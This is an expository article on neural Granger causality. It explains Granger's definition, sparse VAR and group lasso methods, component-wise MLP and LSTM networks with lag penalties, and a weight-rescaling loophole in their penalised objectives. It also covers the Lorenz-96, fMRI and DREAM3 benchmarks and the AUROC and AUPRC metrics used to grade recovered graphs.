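# Neural Granger causality: component-wise and self-explaining networks for many non-linear time series

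## Granger causality and the search for a network of lagged effects

One time series, j, Granger-causes another, i, if adding j's past improves a forecast of i based on the pasts of i and the other observed series. The economist Clive Granger proposed the idea in 1969, and researchers now apply it to brain recordings, gene activity, climate records and economic indicators, mostly where they cannot run experiments. Granger causality concerns prediction, so a Granger-causal link need not be a causal one.

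Neural Granger causality replaces the linear forecasting models of classical econometrics with neural networks. A researcher trains networks to forecast many series from their own pasts and then works out which series each forecast depends on. The result is a directed graph with an arrow j → i wherever j's past helps forecast i. The name comes from *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018). Most of the difficulty is in reading off the graph, because a network can forecast well even when its weights show little about which inputs mattered.

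### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, compared two forecasts of a series X. One has access to U, "all the information in the universe" up to the present. The other has access to everything in U except the past of one series, Y. Write σ²(X | U) for the variance of the error that the best possible forecast still makes. Then Y causes X if

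$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y).$$

If the inequality also holds with X and Y swapped, Granger called the relation feedback.

Nobody has access to U, and Granger admitted that this part of the definition was unreal. His practical version replaces U with a chosen set of recorded series. Causality is then relative to that set, so an arrow may disappear when another series is added.

In their review *Granger Causality*, Shojaie and Fox (2021) give an example with three series. Series 1 affects series 2 after one time step and series 3 after two, while series 2 and 3 have no effect on each other. If an analyst records only series 2 and 3, a standard test will show that series 2 Granger-causes series 3, because series 2 responds first. If the two delays were swapped, the test would show the reverse. Once the model includes series 1, neither series 2 nor series 3 helps to forecast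 the other. Work on networks therefore uses the multivariate definition, in which series j Granger-causes series i only if the past of j improves a forecast of i that already uses the past of every other recorded series.

Conditioning on the past of every series also separates direct links from indirect ones, at least for one-step forecasts. If series 1 drives series 2 and series 2 drives series 3, the past of series 1 may help forecast series 3 two steps ahead, but it adds nothing to the one-step forecast once the past of series 2 is available. *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) defines the edges of a Granger network by this one-step relation and treats effects at longer horizons as indirect.

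### The linear model

Granger suggested linear forecasts for convenience, since the best forecast "may be nonlinear in complicated ways". The multivariate linear model is the vector autoregression, or VAR. Let $x_t$ be the column of values that the p series take at time t, and let K be the maximum lag. Then

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} x_{t-k} + e_t,$$

where each $A^{(k)}$ is a p × p matrix of coefficients and $e_t$ is noise with mean zero. The entry $A^{(k)}_{ij}$ multiplies the value of series j from k steps ago in the forecast of series i. So j does not Granger-cause i exactly when

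$$A^{(1)}_{ij} = A^{(2)}_{ij} = \dots = A^{(K)}_{ij} = 0.$$

One non-zero coefficient at any lag is enough for an edge.

The classical test fits the equation for series i twice, with and without the K lagged values of j, and compares the squared errors. With n usable time points and residual sums of squares $RSS_{full}$ and $RSS_{red}$, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{(RSS_{red} - RSS_{full})/K}{RSS_{full}/(n - pK)},$$

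and a large F counts as evidence for j → i. The test inherits a list of assumptions, which Murphy and Benavoli (2026), in *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels*, restate: the series are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour does not drift over time; the data include every relevant variable; and no effect acts within a single time step. The analyst must also pick K. Too small a K misses slow effects, and too large a K invites overfitting.

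Researchers draw the result in two ways. A summary graph has one node per series and an edge j → i if j affects i at any lag. A lag-resolved graph, also called a full-time or window graph, has a node for each series at each time step, so an edge also shows the delay. In the three-series example, swapping the two delays changes the lag-resolved graph but not the summary graph, which has the edges 1 → 2 and 1 → 3 either way. Feedback between two series makes a loop in the summary graph, but the lag-resolved graph has no loops because every arrow points forward in time.

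### Too many coefficients

A VAR has p × p × K coefficients. With p = 100 and K = 5, that makes 50,000, or 500 for each series forecast. This quickly becomes a problem in the gene data that Tank and colleagues analysed, which consist of 100 series in 46 separate runs of 21 time points. With K = 5, the first five points of each run serve only as inputs, which leaves 46 × 16 = 736 equations for 500 unknowns for each series. With K = 10, there are 506 equations for 1,000 unknowns, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

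Real gene studies can have far more variables than time points. *Dense time-course gene expression profiling of the Drosophila melanogaster innate immune response*, a study of immune genes in fruit flies, describes modelling hundreds of genes from tens of time points. Economists long avoided this problem by keeping their models small. Shojaie and Fox quote a 2005 remark that standard VARs rarely have more than six to eight variables, which are unlikely to include all the relevant information that the definition of Granger causality requires.

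Testing every pair also produces false positives. One hundred series make 9,900 ordered pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would yield about 495 edges even if none existed.

The usual remedy is to assume that most coefficients are zero and fit the model accordingly. The lasso does this by adding a penalty λ Σ|A| to the squared error, where the sum runs over all coefficients and λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty shrinks small coefficients as strongly as large ones, so a coefficient ends up at exactly zero if moving it away from zero would reduce the squared error at a slower rate than λ. A penalty on squared coefficients has a weaker effect as they get smaller, so it leaves many tiny non-zero values and no clear graph.

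For Granger causality, though, the unit of interest is the block of K coefficients that links one series to another. The group lasso penalises the length of that block:

$$\min_{A^{(1)},\dots,A^{(K)}} \; \sum_{t=K+1}^{T} \Big\| x_t - \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} x_{t-k} \Big\|_2^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big\| \big(A^{(1)}_{ij}, \dots, A^{(K)}_{ij}\big) \big\|_2 .$$

Suppose the block of coefficients for the effect of series j on series i has two lags, with values 0.3 and 0.4. The lasso may delete the 0.3 and keep the 0.4. The group lasso penalizes the block's Euclidean length, here 0.5, so it keeps both coefficients or deletes both. If it deletes them, j does not Granger-cause i in the fitted model. With p = 100 series and K = 5 lags, the group lasso selects from 10,000 blocks instead of 50,000 separate coefficients.

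Penalizing coefficients in blocks loses detail about lags, because a block that survives the penalty normally has non-zero values at every lag, including lags with no effect. Basu, Shojaie and Michailidis (2012), in *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure*, point out that the group lasso can recover the right pattern only at the level of whole groups, and they propose an extra thresholding step to remove spurious values within groups. Neural methods use almost the same approach, with blocks of network weights in place of the VAR's blocks of coefficients.

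### Non-linear forecasts

Now let series i follow any function of the past:

$$x_{ti} = g_i(x_{<t1}, \dots, x_{<tp}) + e_{ti},$$

where $x_{<tj}$ stands for the past of series j. Tank and colleagues define non-causality as invariance. Series j is Granger non-causal for series i if $g_i$ returns the same value when j's past changes to any other past, whatever the other series have done. The VAR condition is the special case in which $g_i$ is linear. For an edge to exist, j's past needs to matter only somewhere, perhaps only when a third series is high.

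A product shows what a linear model can miss. Suppose

$$x_{t} = a_{t-1}\, b_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where a and b are independent of each other and over time, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1. Someone who knows that a was 2 at the last step knows that x will be about twice b. But b averages zero, so the best forecast of x from a alone is still 0. Every linear coefficient is zero. An additive model, which forecasts x as f(a) + h(b) with curves f and h of any shape, does no better, because the best f and the best h are both flat. Its error variance is 1.1. A model that can multiply its inputs reaches 0.1, and removing either a or b sends the error back up to 1.1. Both edges are real by Granger's definition, and both the linear and the additive model miss them completely.

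The linear model fails completely only because a and b have mean zero. If b had mean 2, then ab = 2a + a(b − 2), and a linear model would detect the 2a term. So a linear method's score on a non-linear system depends a good deal on the means of the variables.

Some statistical tests assume no particular form for $g_i$, but they perform much worse as the number of inputs grows. *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality* (2025) notes that existing non-parametric tests need very small lag orders and become ineffective, or fail outright, as the lag order grows. Neural networks are attractive here because they can represent products and other interactions that nobody has specified in advance.

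The invariance definition covers only the average forecast. Suppose j's past determines the variance of i while i's expected value stays at zero. Then $g_i$ is constant and there is no edge, although j's past carries information about i. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, gave a broader definition, under which y does not cause x if x is independent of past y given past x. That definition would count this example as causality. Neural methods trained on squared forecast error are designed for the narrower definition.

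### Three test systems

To test whether a method recovers the right graph, researchers need data from a system whose graph they already know. Three simulated systems are common in this literature.

**Lorenz-96.** Karimi and Paul (2009), in *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model*, describe it as a simple model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz developed to study how predictable the weather is. The variables stand for some atmospheric quantity at p points around a circle of latitude, and they follow

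$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F - x_i + x_{i-1}\,(x_{i+1} - x_{i-2}),$$

with indices that wrap around the ring. The forcing constant F feeds every site at a steady rate, the term $-x_i$ drains it, and the product term moves the quantity around the circle. The true parents of series i are therefore i − 2, i − 1, i + 1 and i itself. With p = 20 that makes 60 true edges among 380 possible ones, leaving out self-effects, or about 16%.

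F controls how irregular the data look. Below F = 8/9, every solution settles to the constant value F. *Predictors and Predictands of Linear Response in Spatially Extended Systems* (2020) gives F ≥ 5 as the chaotic range. Weather researchers usually use 40 variables and F = 8, and *ODE Test Problems* (2019) equates a time step of 0.05 with six hours. Researchers working on neural Granger causality also sample at that step, mostly with F = 10 and the harder F = 40. In *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) used 20 series of 500 observations, which cover about four months of simulated weather.

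A linear VAR should find some of the edges here, even though every neighbour acts through a product. If we multiply the equation by $x_i$ and sum around the ring, the product terms cancel. Over a long run, the average of $x^2$ must therefore equal F times the average of x, so the variables have a positive mean. By the argument about ab above, part of each product then looks linear. For small fluctuations around the mean, this linear part contains i + 1 and i − 2, while the contributions of i − 1 cancel. In Marcinkevičs and Vogt's experiments, a linear VAR found most of the edges at F = 10 and few at F = 40.

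The Lorenz-96 benchmark is also an odd choice, because its equations contain no randomness and Granger wrote that his theory does not apply to series without it. In practice, neighbouring series still help prediction, because a forecaster with a handful of lags cannot predict a chaotic series exactly from its own past.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The FMRIB group in Oxford built *NetSim*, a collection of realistic simulated recordings, because almost none of the many methods used to estimate brain networks had been carefully validated. Each simulation starts from a known network of brain regions and turns its activity into the blood signal that a scanner would pick up. Marcinkevičs and Vogt used the third simulation, which has 15 regions, only 200 observations and very few true edges. The slow sampling of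 fMRI adds to the difficulty because, as Shojaie and Fox note, many interactions between neurons happen on finer time scales.

**DREAM3** is the third in a series of public contests in which teams reconstruct biological networks from data. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) describes how the organisers cut subnetworks out of the known gene regulation networks of *E. coli* and yeast, gave each one realistic dynamics, simulated it with differential equations and added a little Gaussian measurement noise. Papers on Granger causality mostly use the five networks with 100 genes. The two from *E. coli* have 125 and 119 edges, and the three from yeast have 166, 389 and 551, which is between 1.2% and 5.6% of the 9,900 possible edges.

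Contestants also received data from simulated experiments that disabled each gene in turn. Those data were so informative that a simple score computed from them would have tied for first place on the 100-gene networks. Tank and colleagues used only the time courses, so contest scores and scores from Granger methods should not be ranked together. The simulation also includes factors missing from the recorded series, which violates the assumption that the data include every relevant variable.

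### Grading a list of edges

Most methods score every ordered pair of series, then apply a cutoff to turn the scores into a graph. With p = 100 series and 100 true edges, close to the *E. coli* networks of DREAM3, 9,800 of the 9,900 candidate edges are false.

Accuracy is useless in this setting because an empty graph is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity (the share of true edges found) and specificity (the share of non-edges left out). An empty graph scores 0.5, the same as guessing. On the simulated fMRI data, Marcinkevičs and Vogt's linear VAR had an accuracy of 0.91 but a balanced accuracy of 0.51, so it found almost none of the true edges.

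Balanced accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a network has 100 true edges and 9,800 non-edges, and a method finds 80 of the true edges but wrongly reports 10% of the non-edges. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. But it reports 980 false edges along with the 80 true ones, so its precision is only 80/1,060, or about 7.5%.

AUROC and AUPRC avoid choosing a cutoff by using all of them. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-edges that the method wrongly reports. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. A random ordering gets an AUROC of 0.5 for any graph and an AUPRC of roughly the share of candidate edges that are true, here 0.01.

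Here are three ways to rank the 9,900 candidates:

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC | True edges in the first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 or 1 |
| True edges spread evenly through the first 2,000 places | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 50 true edges on top, the other 50 scattered at random | 0.75 | 0.51 | 50 |

In the ranking with an AUROC of 0.90, 1,900 of the first 2,000 edges are false. The AUROC is still high because it measures false edges against all the non-edges, and 1,900 is only a fifth of those. A biologist with the budget to check 50 links in the laboratory would much prefer the ranking with the lower AUROC.

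Both patterns appeared in DREAM3. *ENNET*, a paper on inferring gene networks, reports that the runner-up on the 100-gene networks had an AUROC of 0.854 and an AUPRC of 0.209 on the first network. Prill and colleagues describe the opposite case, a fifth-placed team whose ROC curve was barely better than chance, although the top of its list was more precise than that of a random list.

The chance level of AUPRC rises with the share of true edges, from about 0.01 on an *E. coli* network to 0.16 on Lorenz-96 with 20 series, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is strong on the *E. coli* network but weak on Lorenz-96. Scores also depend on whether the grader counts the effect of each series on itself. These self-effects are usually the easiest to find. Marcinkevičs and Vogt leave them out, and they say this partly explains why their results for other groups' methods differ from the published ones.

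## One neural network per series, with sparse inputs

The obvious neural version of a VAR, and a common design for forecasting, is a single network that forecasts all p series at once from their last K values. This design is poor for finding a graph because every forecast passes through the same hidden layer.

A hidden layer is a row of intermediate numbers, called units, which the network computes from its inputs and then combines into its outputs. Take two series whose latest values are a and b, and a network with two hidden units, linear ones to keep the arithmetic simple:

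$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b.$$

The network forecasts the first series as ½h₁ + ½h₂, which equals a, and the second as ½h₁ − ½h₂, which equals b. Each series depends only on its own past, so the graph has no edge between them, yet all eight weights are non-zero. Deleting the weights that lead out of b would spoil the second forecast, which depends on them.

We could require that no hidden unit both receives b and feeds the first forecast. That would guarantee that b has no effect on that forecast, but it divides the hidden units among the outputs, and with enough such requirements the outputs would share few units. Tank, Covert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality*, instead train a separate network for every series. They also object that a shared network assumes the same lags for every output, although one series may respond after one step and another after ten.

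The same researchers had already put a group lasso on input weights in *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* (2017). The numbers below come from the final version of their later paper, published in a journal in 2021.

In this component-wise design, each forecasting function $g_i$ from the previous section has its own network. If every weight leading out of b in the first network is zero, b has no effect on the first series, but the second network can still use b. The training problem also splits into p independent problems, which can be solved in parallel.

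Using a separate network for each series requires many more weights than sharing one network. With p = 100, K = 5 and 10 hidden units, one shared network has about 6,000 weights, while 100 separate networks have about 501,000 in total, nearly all of them in the first layers. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024) lists the need for a separate model per target among the limitations of this approach.

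### The cMLP

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain feed-forward network. The component-wise version, the cMLP, forecasts series i with one hidden layer as follows:

$$h_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} W^{(k)} x_{t-k} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{ti} = v^\top h_t + c.$$

Here σ is a fixed function applied to each hidden unit, usually the logistic or tanh. Each $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix with one row per hidden unit and one column per series. Column j, written $W^{(k)}_j$, holds the weights from series j's value k steps ago to the hidden units.

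These columns, taken together for all K lags, form one block, $W_j$. Series j can influence the forecast only through this block, so if the whole block is zero, the forecast is the same whatever j's past was. This is the definition of Granger non-causality from the previous section. The block corresponds to the K coefficients that link j to i in a VAR, but with 10 hidden units and five lags it has 50 weights instead of five.

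Training minimises the squared forecast error plus a penalty on each block:

$$\min \; \sum_{t} \big(x_{ti} - g_i(x_{<t})\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} \Omega(W_j).$$

The penalty Ω is some measure of the block's length, and the choice of Ω decides what the fitted network shows about lags.

### The cLSTM

A cMLP needs a maximum lag. A recurrent network does not, because it reads the series one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control what the memory keeps. At each step it computes

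$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1}) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W^{in} x_t + U^{in} h_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \sigma(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1}) \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \sigma(c_t),
\end{aligned}
$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory c survives, the input gate i controls how much new material enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory shows in the hidden state h. The forecast is a weighted sum of the entries of h.

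The new observation $x_t$ enters the cLSTM through four input matrices, which Tank and colleagues stack vertically. With H hidden units, column j of the stack holds the 4H weights through which series j can affect the gates and the memory. If that column is zero, series j has no effect on the forecast. A group lasso on the columns therefore selects input series for the cLSTM, as a penalty on blocks does for the cMLP. The U matrices, which carry the memory from step to step, are not penalised.

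A cLSTM applies the same input weights at every time step, so the column has no separate entries for separate lags, and the result is a summary graph without delays. To recover the lags, Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022), in *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, multiply the value of series j from k steps ago by two learned numbers, one for the series and one for the lag, and penalise those numbers instead of the network's weights. On simulated linear data whose true lags were 3, 4 and 5, a cLSTM with this addition picked out the right lags. The change had mixed results for finding edges.

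The claim of "no maximum lag" also needs qualification. To train on long recordings, Tank and colleagues cut them into equal pieces and treat each piece as an independent series. In their analysis of human motion data, the pieces were 20 steps long, so that model could not learn an effect with a delay of 20 steps or more.

### Three penalties and the choice of lags

Write $\|\cdot\|$ for the length of a set of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Tank and colleagues compare three penalties for the cMLP:

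$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{group:} \quad & \Omega(W_j) = \|W_j\| \\
\text{mixed:} \quad & \Omega(W_j) = \alpha \|W_j\| + (1-\alpha) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|W_j^{(k)}\| \\
\text{hierarchical:} \quad & \Omega(W_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \big(W_j^{(k)}, W_j^{(k+1)}, \dots, W_j^{(K)}\big) \big\|
\end{aligned}
$$

The group penalty treats the block as a single unit, as in the linear group lasso. The mixed penalty, which the paper calls the group sparse group lasso, also penalizes each lag separately, so it can drop individual lags inside a block it keeps.

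The hierarchical penalty uses nested groups of lags. With K = 3 the groups are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {3}, so lag 1 belongs to one group and lag 3 belongs to all three. Suppose the weights of series j have total length 1. The hierarchical penalty is 1 if they all sit at lag 1 and 3 if they all sit at lag 3, while the group and mixed penalties equal 1 in both cases. A long lag therefore has to reduce the forecast error much more than a short one to stay in the model, and the longest lags drop out first as λ rises.

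Once lag 3 is in the model, including the shorter lags adds almost nothing to the hierarchical penalty. Adding weights of length 0.01 at lag 1 raises the length of the group {1, 2, 3} from 1 to 1.00005 and does not change the other two groups. So the fitted block normally has non-zero weights at every lag up to some cut-off and zeros beyond it. The hierarchical penalty therefore selects a maximum lag for each pair of series, but it cannot be expected to show that an effect acts at lag 3 only. The mixed penalty can do this, at least in principle.

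Tank and colleagues checked the lag selection on data from a linear VAR with 10 series. Each series depended on itself and two others, with coefficients of 0.1 at lags 1, 2 and 3, and the cMLP allowed up to five lags. With λ at about 0.0004, the network included some lags beyond 3 and a few false edges. With λ at about 0.0008, it recovered the lags and edges almost perfectly for the one output series they show, and a linear VAR with the same penalty did not do noticeably better. But the test suits the penalty, because every true effect started at lag 1 and had no gaps.

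### A proximal step by hand

All three penalties have a sharp corner at zero, which is what makes exact zeros possible. Ordinary gradient descent handles corners badly: it leaves weights hovering near zero without landing on it. Tank and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which splits each update into two moves. The first is a normal gradient step on the squared error with step size γ. The second shrinks the block:

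$$W_j \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\|W_j\|}\Big)\, W_j.$$

This subtracts γλ from the block's length and keeps its direction. If the length is below γλ, the whole block becomes exactly zero.

Suppose γλ = 0.2, and after the gradient step one series' block has length 0.5 and another's has length 0.15. The first block is multiplied by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, so its length becomes 0.3. The second becomes zero because its length is below 0.2. This removes the edge from its series to the series being predicted.

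An input series can re-enter the network after its block of weights has been set to zero. The next gradient step gives the block a length of γ times the gradient's length, and the shrinking step sets it back to zero unless the gradient is longer than λ. The linear lasso applies the same rule to single coefficients.

Now suppose the weights at lags 1 and 2 of the same series have lengths 0.5 and 0.15. If both lags are in a single group, the group's length is √(0.5² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.522, and both shrink by the same factor of 0.617, to 0.31 and 0.09. Lag 2 stays nonzero even though its own length is below the threshold.

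With nested groups, the algorithm starts with the smallest group, which contains only lag 2. Its length is 0.15, so it becomes zero. The larger group then contains 0.5 and 0, so its length is 0.5. It shrinks to 0.3, which leaves lag 1 at 0.30 and lag 2 at exactly zero.

Swapping the two lengths gives a different picture:

| Penalty | Lag 1 = 0.50, lag 2 = 0.15 | Lag 1 = 0.15, lag 2 = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
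| Group | 0.31 and 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.31 |
| Hierarchical | 0.30 and 0 | 0.06 and 0.12 |
| Mixed | 0.10 and 0 | 0 and 0.10 |

In the right-hand column, the hierarchical penalty shrinks lag 2 twice, first alone and then with lag 1, but keeps both lags. The mixed penalty keeps only lag 2. The values for the mixed penalty follow the algorithm published by Tank and colleagues, which applies the full threshold to each lag and again to the whole block. The formula with α would divide the threshold between the lags and the block, and so shrink less.

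Other optimisers work about as well, at least in an easy setting. On Lorenz-96 with 1,000 observations and 10 hidden units, plain proximal descent gave the cMLP an AUROC of 0.980 at F = 10 and 0.941 at F = 40. A version that searches for the best step size scored 0.980 and 0.938. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, scored 0.983 and 0.951 and was the fastest. However, it does not produce exact zeros, so the user has to choose a cut-off below which weights count as zero.

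Tank and colleagues report that they needed no random restarts to find the right edges. But in the notes to their code, *Neural-GC*, Covert, Tank and colleagues warn that training first without the penalty and then with it can give a different result from training with the penalty throughout. The code also lets the user refit the network with the selected inputs fixed, since the penalty leaves the surviving weights too small.

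To compute AUROC, Tank and colleagues train the networks at a range of λ values and record which blocks are zero at each value. An edge that remains under a strong penalty ranks above one that disappears under a weaker penalty. With 20 series and 20 values of λ, this takes 400 fits.

### When the size of the weights misleads

If all the input weights for a series are zero, it has no effect on the forecast. Tank and colleagues note that this is sufficient for non-causality but not necessary. For example, two hidden units could have identical input weights and biases, with nonzero weights on series j, and enter the forecast with weights +1 and −1. Their contributions would cancel exactly, so series j would have no effect through them even though its block of input weights is not zero.

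Tank and colleagues argue that the penalty steers training away from such arrangements, and their simulations support this. A short proof shows that a network with exact cancellation is never at a local minimum of the penalised objective. Multiplying all of j's weights by a factor between 0 and 1 has the same effect on the forecast as multiplying j's past by that factor. If the forecast does not depend on j's past, this scaling lowers the penalty and leaves the forecast unchanged.

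Exact cancellation is rare in a fit to a few hundred observations. More often the network has picked up a weak accidental link to series j. Whether that link survives depends on how heavily it is penalized, which leads to a more serious problem.

Many networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. So if we multiply all first-layer weights and biases by 0.01 and the output weights by 100, the network computes exactly the same function. Two blocks with lengths 0.5 and 0.15 now have lengths 0.005 and 0.0015, and their group penalty falls from 0.65λ to 0.0065λ. By repeating this rescaling, we can bring the penalty as close to zero as we like without losing forecast accuracy, so the objective, taken literally, does not favour sparsity for any λ.

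Horváth and colleagues identified this problem, which they call a degenerated objective. Their example is a forecast of the form $v_1 w_1^\top x_1 + v_2 w_2^\top x_2$ with a penalty on $|v_1| + |v_2|$ only. Halving both v's and doubling both w's leaves the forecast unchanged and halves the penalty. They fix this by dividing each w by its length, so that it can't grow to compensate for a smaller v. With ReLU units, they apply this normalisation in every layer.

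Tank and colleagues describe the logistic function and tanh as the typical choices for σ. These functions do not scale exactly, but the problem remains. For small z, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so 10·tanh(0.1z) closely approximates z, giving 0.997 at z = 1 and 1.974 at z = 2. A tanh network can therefore represent a linear forecast with tiny input weights and large output weights, at almost no penalty. With enough hidden units, it can build curved functions in a similar way, using large output weights that nearly cancel.

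The published objective does not prevent this, because its penalty covers only the input weights and the shrinking step does not change later layers. The benchmark package causalcompass, whose cMLP page refers to the group's own code, has a sparsity penalty with a default strength of 0.005 and a separate ridge penalty (a penalty on squared weights) with a default of 0.01. The documentation does not state which layers the ridge penalty covers.

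If it covers the later layers, it closes the loophole. Let A be the sum of the block lengths, B the sum of squared output weights, and μ the strength of the ridge penalty. Scaling the first layer by c and the output layer by 1/c gives a total penalty of

$$\lambda c A + \frac{\mu B}{c^2},$$

which is smallest at $c = (2\mu B / \lambda A)^{1/3}$. That is a definite positive number, so the weights settle at some scale instead of drifting towards zero. The drawback is that sparsity now depends on two strengths instead of one.

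Horváth and colleagues conclude that earlier methods do not promote sparsity at any setting of λ, but Tank and colleagues got sparse and largely correct graphs. Both can be right, because the degeneracy concerns the best possible solution, and training stops well before the weights reach it. The graph then depends on the step size, the number of steps and the starting weights as well as on λ, which fits the warning about pretraining in the code's notes.

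The same reasoning shows that λ is not comparable between networks of different widths. Replacing one ReLU unit with four copies, each with its input weights divided by four and its output weight unchanged, leaves the function the same but halves the length of each block. Tank and colleagues found that wider networks did better on Lorenz-96. In single runs with 1,000 observations at F = 40, going from 5 to 100 hidden units raised AUROC from 0.910 to 0.945 for the cMLP and from 0.869 to 0.952 for the cLSTM. They suggest that extra units make it easier to forecast well at a low penalty.

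Units matter for a similar reason. If a series is recorded in thousands, so that 5,000 becomes 5, its weights must be a thousand times larger to have the same effect, and the penalty is much larger too. Anyone using these methods should standardise the series first, as Horváth and colleagues did with their brain recordings.

### The original results on Lorenz-96

Tank and colleagues simulated Lorenz-96 with 20 series and varied the forcing F and the number of observations T. Both models had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the cMLP used the hierarchical penalty with K = 5.

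They compared them with two other ways of getting a graph out of LSTMs. The IMV-LSTM learns attention weights, which set how much each input counts at each moment, and uses the average weight as the score for an edge. The leave-one-out LSTM follows Granger's definition almost literally. It trains one network on all the series and another on all except j, and scores the edge by how much the error rises without j.

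| AUROC | F = 10, T = 250 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 | F = 40, T = 250 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.955 |
| cLSTM | 0.813 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.751 | 0.878 | 0.944 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.637 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.690 |
| Leave-one-out LSTM | 0.479 | 0.494 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.511 |

The cMLP beats the cLSTM in every column, though the gap is small at T = 1,000. These are averages over five random initialisations.

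I think the last row is the most informative, because the method closest to Granger's own definition did no better than guessing. Tank and colleagues give two reasons. An LSTM without a penalty overfits on so little data, whether or not it is given the right series, and when one series is missing, the others may carry much of the same signal. Comparing two noisy errors is a weak test when the networks are this flexible.

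The cMLP does not always outperform the cLSTM. On linear data with effects at lags 1 and 2, the cLSTM scored higher with 500 observations (0.925 against 0.883) and 1,000 (0.978 against 0.951).

The three penalties differ a lot. Tank and colleagues compared them on Lorenz-96 with F = 20, 750 observations and 10 hidden units:

| AUROC | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.805 |
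| Mixed | 0.901 | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| Hierarchical | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

At K = 20 each network has 4,000 first-layer weights and only 730 usable observations. Performance under the group penalty declines as useless lags are added, while performance under the hierarchical penalty barely changes. Tank and colleagues conclude that users can set K to a large value without much risk. Lorenz-96 is a favourable case for that conclusion, because its equations contain no delays and the most recent values are the most useful. A system whose effects appear only after ten steps would be a harder test, because the hierarchical penalty is heavier on long lags.

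The Lorenz-96 comparison also has no linear model. Horváth and colleagues tested one, again at F = 20. With 250, 750 and 1,500 observations, a linear VAR reached AUROCs of 0.839, 0.967 and 0.991, while a cMLP with two hidden layers reached 0.885, 0.976 and 0.999. The neural network did better, but by less than the earlier comparison might suggest.

They also found that the VAR nearly always had the worst forecast error but was among the best at finding edges. They argue that a model can find an edge without forecasting well, as long as including the right input reduces the error by a little more than it increases the penalty. The positive mean of Lorenz-96 also helps the VAR at moderate F, as the previous section explained.

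Horváth and colleagues' results suggest that cLSTMs need careful tuning. Their cLSTM, with two recurrent layers of 10 units, scored 0.508 (chance level) with 250 observations and 0.730 with 750. Tank and colleagues' cLSTM scored 0.751 with 250 observations at the harder F = 40. The two groups used different layer sizes, penalties and optimisers, and Horváth and colleagues suspect that their LSTMs needed more tuning.

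### Newer predictors in the same design

The design works with any forecaster, not just an MLP or LSTM, as long as each series has its own copy and each input enters through a block of weights that a penalty can set to zero. Two other kinds of network have attracted attention since 2024.

**Kolmogorov-Arnold networks**, or KANs, learn a curve where an MLP learns a number. In an MLP, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each unit then applies a fixed curve such as tanh. In a KAN, each connection has its own curve, and the units just add up what they receive. The usual form of the curve is

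$$\phi(x) = w_b\, b(x) + s(x),$$

where b is a fixed smooth function, $w_b$ is its base weight, and s is a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces.

*Granger Causality Detection with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) applies KANs to neural Granger causality and compares them with MLPs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Time Series Granger Causality Inference* (2025) extracts the base weights from the KAN layers and combines a sparsity penalty with a ridge penalty. It also analyses the series in reversed time, where a series that truly leads another should lag it instead.

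A base weight of zero removes only the first term in the formula above, so series j can still act through the spline. A graph read from the base weights can therefore miss causal links unless the penalties also remove the spline.

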